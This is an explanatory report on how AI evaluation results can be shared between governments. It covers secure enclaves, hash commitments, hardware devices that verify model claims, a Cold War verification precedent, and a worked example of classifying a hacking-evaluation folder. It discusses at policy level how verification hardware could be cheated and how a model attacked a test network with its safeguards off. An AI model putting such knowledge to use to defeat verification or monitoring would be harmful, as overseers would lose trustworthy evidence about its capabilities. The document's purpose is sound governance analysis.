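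Google also signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint through its own services. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud company, unless that company colludes with the chip maker. Here the cloud company also owned the model under test, so the testers had to trust Google more than "double-blind" suggests. Using another company's cloud would remove part of the problem, but the code would still be unchecked.

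In Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports only the weaker claim that Google could have seen the prompts only by abusing code or services that the testers could not fully inspect. That was probably enough protection for the prompts in this trial. A government with test items based on intelligence reports should want the gaps closed before taking part.

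An outside audit would help, because everyone who wrote the technical report works for an organisation that took part. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit by the security company Trail of Bits of an enclave system that Meta built to process private messages with AI. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough to let attackers bypass the privacy protection. They also describe how the problems were fixed, so the audit supports inspecting enclaves more than avoiding them.

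#### What it costs

Running in an enclave slows computation by less than 5 per cent, according to Nvidia, but coordinating the people involved takes longer. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a smaller trial in 2024, in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the British institute rehearsed the method with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers needed 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the other 96 per cent agreeing on what to run. These timings exclude the legal agreements. In 2026, Trask and colleagues named those agreements and code review as the main obstacle.

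Larger models will be harder to handle this way. The H100 in the trial has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1.05-terabyte model would need at least 14 such chips for its weights alone. The 2024 team warned that when many chips work together, the timing of the messages between them might reveal something about the model. Nobody has reported a trial on a cluster of that size with both sides' real secrets.

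The results can leak information even if the enclave works perfectly. In the AVERI test, the testers received the model's answers and judged them by hand, and Google could see neither the questions nor the answers. A dishonest tester could use such a session to collect training data or get help with an attack, and the developer would have no record of it. With a friendly institute, a limit on the number of prompts may be enough. With a rival, the enclave should grade the answers itself and release only the total score.

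A more basic difficulty for rivals is that the enclaves in both trials also depended on chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia and on clouds run by Google and Microsoft, all American companies. A British institute may be confident that these companies would not collude against it, but a Chinese institute would have to assume that the American government could order them to. Until both sides trust the same hardware, enclaves are mainly a tool for allies. The American government is among those developing enclaves, through a research agreement between NIST, which houses CAISI, and OpenMined.

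### Confirming a claim without revealing what lies behind it

Verification gives a partner even less information than a secure test, since it only has to confirm or refute a claim. The simplest version needs no special hardware. Suppose an institute wants to be able to prove that it did not change its test after seeing a rival's model. Before the exchange, it publishes a hash of the test file, which reveals nothing useful about the contents if the file is long. If a dispute arises, the institute shows the file to a referee, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one.

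The same method doesn't protect a short secret by itself. If the institute published the hash of a whole-number score between 0 and 100, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. The institute can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the score before hashing it, and keeping that number secret until it wants to reveal the score.

A hash shows that a file has not changed, but not that a statement about the file is true. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device for checking such statements. It would add to AI chips a processor that monitors what they do, in an enclosure that resists tampering. Suppose a developer claims that its secret model scores below 20 per cent on a partner's secret test of hacking ability. The device could check the claim like this:

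1. The developer gives the partner the hash of the model's weights.
2. The partner loads its test in encrypted form, so that the developer can't read it.
3. The device computes the hash of the model in front of it and stops if the two don't match.
4. It runs the test and compares the score with the 20 per cent limit.
5. It signs a statement that says only whether this model stayed below the limit on this test.

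The same hardware could prove that the developer had run certain tests at regular intervals during training, so a partner could track a dangerous skill as it developed. The 2024 enclave trial was a rough prototype of one part of this idea, a test that keeps both sides' information secret. The tamper-resistant hardware is the expensive part to introduce, because a government could rely on it only in data centres that had installed it.

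The partner also needs to know that the model it tested is the model that people use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) mentions a Microsoft service that lets outsiders verify which versions of a model and its standing instructions are approved. If a developer ran its public service this way, anyone could compare the version on sale with the version that passed the test.

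Even a yes-or-no answer reveals a little information, and each further answer can reveal more. If the partner may ask whether the score is above 50, then above 25 or 75, and so on, seven answers are enough to find any whole-number score between 0 and 100. The parties should therefore agree on the thresholds and the number of questions before the first check.

Verification can also expose details of the equipment. Bucknall and colleagues note that two countries may have to explain their chips to each other before jointly designing a device to monitor them. Some proposals avoid this by using a device that works the same way on any chip. Another suggestion is to keep a second method in reserve, such as spot checks on chip shipments, in case someone defeats the first. Mathematical proof that a model will behave safely would be better still, but the methods for producing such proofs can't yet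 handle language models.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. A treaty they signed in 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure explosions on each other's territory. The Americans wanted to bury a cable near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the faster the cable shortens, the more powerful the explosion. The Soviets preferred distant seismometers, which require much less access to the test site.

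In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods on two real explosions, one in Nevada in August and one near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. Each side's specialists worked at the other's test site. The cable could also pick up electrical signals that revealed something about the bomb's design, so the rules that the two countries agreed in 1990 let the host fit a device that blocked those signals without affecting the measurement of the shock wave.

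The treaty came into force that December, 16 years after its signing. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control. Relations were improving quickly at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the experiment contributed. But it gave both governments evidence about the methods from explosions they had both measured. Before that, they had relied mostly on their own experts' opinions.

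The comparison with AI is imperfect. An explosion has one yield, which several instruments can measure independently, while a model's score depends on the test and on how well testers elicit its abilities. A country can also copy a model and keep the copy somewhere inspectors never visit.

Rivals could do a trial run by installing a verification device on a few chips and giving it an open-weight model whose score both already know. Each side's engineers would then check whether the device reported the right score, and try to cheat it or get other information out of it. Because the model's weights are already public, neither country would lose a secret if they succeeded.

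## A worked classification, and how mistakes show themselves

Most exchanges start with a folder of files, without a treaty or special hardware, and someone has to decide who may have each file. In this invented example, a government institute has tested the hacking skills of an unreleased model from a company in its own country. With its safeguards switched off, the model attacked a simulated office network 20 times and took control of it 6 times. In one attempt, it got in through a previously unreported flaw in a file-transfer program made by a company in a third country.

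The folder holds seven items:

- the score
- the test items, which are the files for the simulated network and the grading rules
- the elicitation settings
- the transcripts of all 20 attempts
- a two-page summary of the safeguards that the developer plans to use
- a description of the unpatched flaw
- the test software, which runs the tasks but contains none of them, and which the institute has already put online

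### Before the model's release

The eight-step procedure starts by splitting the package into items and identifying what kind each one is. The folder is already divided, but the summary of safeguards needs to be split further. Most of it describes filters and monitoring in general terms, but one line states how many requests per hour lead the developer to flag an account. None of the three recipients needs that line, so the institute removes it.

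The institute next weighs the harms and benefits of sharing. An ally that hears about the score can warn its own companies. A competitor that gets the elicitation settings can improve its own models. The description of the flaw is most useful to the program's maker, which is not one of the three recipients, so the institute sends the maker full details the same day.

For the starting tiers, Thurnherr puts the score among the items to withhold, the test items and settings in the case-by-case tier, and the software among the items to share. She does not list the other three, so the institute has to apply her two questions to them. The transcripts and the flaw would help an attacker if they leaked, so the institute withholds them. It cannot tell whether the summary contains trade secrets until the developer answers.

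The institute then adjusts for detail. The test items and settings are exact enough for someone to repeat the test, so the institute moves them from "case by case" to "withhold" for the network. Its contract with the developer lets it pass results to the ally. Anything else that contains the developer's information needs the developer's consent, and every unpublished item needs an export check.

Six successes in 20 attempts is a score of 30 per cent, but with so few attempts the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 15 to 52 per cent. If the institute reports only "15 to 50 per cent", the ally loses almost nothing, because the exact score would not have supported a more precise conclusion. For the same reason, a rival would learn nearly as much from the band as from the exact score, so rounding gives little protection. Rounding would hide more if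 the institute had made more attempts, because with 60 successes in 200 the interval would narrow to about 24 to 37 per cent.

A band is still better for the ally, because nobody will then mistake a change from 6 successes to 7 for progress. Jackson and colleagues describe an AI risk assessment method that also gives estimates in bands and records the assumptions and uncertainty behind them.

| Item | Close ally | Multi-country network | Rival government |
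|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Share as a band; the ally can warn its companies | Withhold; a leak could reach competitors before release | Withhold; it shows what an unreleased model can do |
| Test items | Case by case; worth the risk of a leak only if the ally will run the test | Withhold; every extra copy makes a leak likelier | Withhold; the rival could train a model on them |
| Elicitation settings | Case by case; useful if the ally is testing similar models | Withhold; a thief could use them on other models | Withhold; the rival could improve its own models at once |
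| Transcripts | Withhold; they contain worked attacks, though the ally's staff could read a few at the institute | Withhold; they are too long to check for the developer's secrets | Withhold; they contain worked attacks and training material |
| Summary of safeguards | Share if the developer agrees; it helps the ally judge the danger after release | Case by case; the developer may object before release | Withhold; it hints at what the developer fears its model can do |
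| Unpatched flaw | Withhold the details but advise on protection; the ally cannot repair the program | Withhold the details; advise on protection only if attacks have begun, because the advice hints at the flaw | Withhold; the rival could exploit it before the repair |
| Test software | Share; it saves the ally work | Share; it makes members' results comparable | Share; the rival can already download it |

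The network's column is nearly as strict as the rival's, but mostly because information could leak before release. Its restrictions are therefore more likely to ease once the work is released.

Before sending anything, the institute reads the chosen items together and schedules a review of the folder in three months, or earlier if the developer releases the model or the maker repairs the flaw.

### Six months after the release

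By now anyone can buy the model, and the developer has published a general description of its safeguards. Rival developers' best models do about as well on public hacking tests. The maker of the file-transfer program has released a patch, and nearly all its users have installed it. The institute still uses the same test on new models.

| Item | Close ally | Multi-country network | Rival government | Reason |
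|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Share the exact figure | Share | Share | Customers can test the model, and the rival has similar ones |
| Test items | Case by case | Withhold | Withhold | No change, because a leak would still spoil the test |
| Elicitation settings | Share | Case by case | Withhold | Friendly institutes can now test the model themselves; the settings could still improve a rival's models |
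| Transcripts | Share a small, checked sample | Case by case, and only a sample | Withhold | Partners can check the grading; the full set still contains worked attacks |
| Summary of safeguards | Share | Share | Share | The developer has published the same information |
| Unpatched flaw, now repaired | Share | Share | Share | Few systems remain exposed |
| Test software | Share | Share | Share | No change, because it was already public |

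Thirteen of the 21 decisions have changed, most of them because of the release. The ally gets the exact score and the network gets a score for the first time, because a leak can no longer spoil the developer's launch. The rival gets the score because its own developers have caught up. If they had not, the institute would decide case by case.

The ally can now buy the model, but only with safeguards, so the institute shares its elicitation settings. If the ally's testers succeed once in 20 attempts, they need those settings to find out whether the safeguards or their own weaker prompts explain the difference from the institute's result. Other members of the network have the same need, but a leak from any of them could help criminals, who have not caught up with the leading developers. The institute therefore decides case by case whether to share the settings with them.

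A few transcripts would let the ally check how the institute graded the attempts, and the developer has less reason to object to sharing them now that the model is on sale. A network member with a specific question about the grading might get the same sample. The summary of safeguards can go to all three recipients without the developer's consent because it contains nothing new.

The three changes to the flaw are unrelated to the model's release. If most users had not installed the repair, the institute would still share the details only with the maker.

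The line the institute removed from the summary has become more sensitive because attackers can now open accounts and stay just below the limit.

### Five mistakes and their signs

Several mistakes are easy to make with a folder like this one, and a colleague who knows the signs can often catch them.

An official might mark the whole folder according to its most sensitive line, the description of the flaw. That would hold back the test software, which anyone can download, and the ally would get no warning about the model. One sign of a mistake is that every page has the same marking. Another is that similar facts are marked differently in different places, because people guessed. In *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), GAO questioned the classification of 29 of 111 recent Pentagon documents (26 per cent), and inconsistent treatment of similar information within a document was one of the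 two main reasons.

The 9/11 Commission proposed that writers separate what they know from how they know it, and start each report with the version that the most people can read. That remedy would work here too. The institute could put a one-sentence warning about the model on the first page and leave the evidence for later pages.

The opposite mistake is to treat the folder as harmless because it came from a safety test. The elicitation settings also came from a safety test, and they could make a rival's models better at hacking. A reviewer has probably made this mistake if their recorded answer to "who could misuse this?" describes the good intentions of the people who produced the material. One check is to ask an engineer who builds models whether a competitor would want the file.

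Items can also reveal sensitive information when read together. Suppose the maker of the file-transfer program publishes a notice thanking the institute for finding the flaw, and the institute's website says that it was testing the developer's next model that week. A reader could guess that the unreleased model can find unknown flaws, which is more alarming than the score. The institute should ask the maker to leave out the credit until the model is released. An institute is likely to miss such combinations if separate teams approve its publications and nobody can list what it sent out last month.

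Fear of such combinations can also lead to excessive secrecy. According to *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's report from the 1990s, the US government worried in 1986 that adversaries could piece together technical secrets from databases of unclassified information. It proposed a new category of protected information but dropped the idea after an outcry over government control of commercial databases.

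If nobody sets a review date, the list of withheld items only grows, and staff cannot say what would allow them to release a particular item. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes an agency where four people had the power to classify new information but had not used it in nearly 15 years. The agency had a classification guide, but none of the employees interviewed had heard of it.

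Shared items need review dates too. Thurnherr warns that a strategy or research agenda may be harder to correct once an institute has given it to several partners. The institute cannot recall the copies, but it can send a correction if someone remembers to check.

Finally, an official may assume that the recipient will keep the item to itself. The warning sign is a record that names an organisation but no people and has no rule about passing the item on. American intelligence agencies use the marking ORCON, which forbids recipients to pass information on without the originator's approval. The institute could agree on a similar rule with its ally that also covers whether the ally's contractors and intelligence services may see the score.

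Such an agreement can also reduce secrecy. Some officials admitted to the Moynihan Commission that they had classified information improperly because they did not trust other agencies to protect it. A rule about onward sharing that they could rely on would have given them less reason to do so.

### AI cases of too much and too little disclosure

A recipient can pass sensitive material on quickly. In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA language models. About a week later, someone posted a public download link on an online forum. Meta's approval process had checked who received the weights but could not control what they did next. In July the company released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, much more widely, so it may not have considered the leak very harmful.

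OpenAI may have disclosed too little about a security breach. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that an intruder had entered the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI. It believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Even if it was right, other developers went more than a year without a public warning that intruders might target their staff discussions.

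Reports on the international network's joint hacking test contradict each other, and outsiders cannot check them without the models' names. This is a smaller case of too little disclosure.

These cases cannot show which mistake is more common, because a leak on a public forum is easy to notice, while an ally that never receives a warning may not know there was one to send.

### What official inquiries found about over-classification

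The American government has studied its own excessive secrecy for decades without measuring it. In *Statement of Rep. Christopher Shays*, the congressman cited estimates of excessive secrecy ranging from 10 to 90 per cent of all secrets. He explained that earlier inquiries could not find the true figure because nobody knew how many secrets the government had.

At a congressional hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, estimated that 50 per cent of classified information was overclassified. William Leonard, who oversaw classification across the government, thought the share might be slightly higher where officials had to use their judgement, according to Government Executive's *Agencies misuse classification authority, managers say* (2004). However, GAO points out that Haave's figure included information classified at too high a level, such as Top Secret instead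 of Secret. The figure therefore does not mean that half of all classified information could have been made public.

Inspections give firmer numbers, but on a narrower question. GAO found at least one marking error in 84 per cent of the 111 documents it reviewed, and improper instructions about when to declassify in 25 per cent. The documents came from five Pentagon offices and were not a random sample, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. In its later inspections, the Information Security Oversight Office found errors or discrepancies in 34 per cent of 161 documents. The most common error was a missing list of sources, but that does not show that a document should have been public.

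Inspectors focus on paperwork partly because they have no generally accepted definition of over-classification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* notes. Poor paperwork can also cause misclassification. Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general blamed incomplete or inaccurate classification guides for a higher risk of both over- and under-classification. When the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine classification guides from three agencies, only one met all the requirements.

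The financial cost of unnecessary secrecy is also unclear. In 2008 the government and its contractors spent $9.85 billion on protecting classified information, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009), but that figure includes justified secrets. More recent data are erratic. Agencies' reported spending on investigations for security clearances fell from $1.5 billion in the 2021 financial year to about $300 million in 2023, then rose to $983 million in 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office could not tell whether the earlier falls reflected real savings or different accounting.

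In the best-known example of harm, the 9/11 Commission found that the National Security Agency had information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al-Hazmi, later one of the hijackers, in January 2000. The agency had not distributed it, and other officials could have obtained it by asking but did not. The commission blamed the requirement that people show a "need to know" before they receive information, which assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need it. This does not prove that wider sharing would have prevented the attacks.

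Excessive secrecy may also weaken the protection of real secrets. The Moynihan Commission reported that many people inside the government believed the system classified too much and still failed to protect the most important information, though the commission's chapter presents this as a perception and does not measure it. One possible reason is that officials who often see secret markings on old news have less reason to take the next marking seriously. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 inquiry, was "absolutely amazed and appalled" at how much of the classified information he read had already been in the media, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers seek incentives to reduce classification of information* (2004).

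The problem persisted into 2026, when the Public Interest Declassification Board complained in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* that some of the 9/11 Commission's own records were still classified after more than two decades, against the commission's stated wishes.

### How far this evidence applies to AI

The explanation of why officials withhold too much carries over best. The 9/11 Commission observed that officials risked criminal, civil or internal penalties for sharing information but no punishment for withholding it. An AI institute's staff face much the same imbalance. If the score in the example leaked from the ally, the developer would complain and might stop cooperating, whereas an ally that never received the score would not know it had anything to complain about.

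The percentages don't apply well to a small institute. During the six years before the Moynihan Commission reported, 94 per cent of American classification decisions were "derivative", meaning someone copied an earlier marking or followed a guide. About three million people could make such decisions. A small institute that considers each item separately should make fewer mistakes by habit, but it has less experience and fewer precedents to follow.

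The failures to share information before September 2001 were mostly between agencies of one government. They are a stronger argument for sending a warning to a close ally than to a large network, and they give little guidance on what to tell a rival. Even the 9/11 Commission, which wanted much more sharing, accepted that foreign spies were still a real danger.

Delay probably matters more for AI. American agencies argue over decades-old records that mainly interest historians. A warning about a model's hacking skills may be useful for only a few months, so an institute that reviewed its secrets once a year could release it too late to help anyone.

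The inquiries may also give a one-sided picture, because several of them began with complaints about secrecy. An AI institute can collect its own evidence by auditing its decisions. Each year it could pick 50 at random, covering both shared and withheld items, and ask a second reviewer to classify the items without seeing the original classifications. If the reviewer disagreed with 13 of the decisions, the disagreement rate would be 26 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 16 to 40 per cent. An audit of this size could reveal a serious problem, but detecting a small improvement would take several years of audits.
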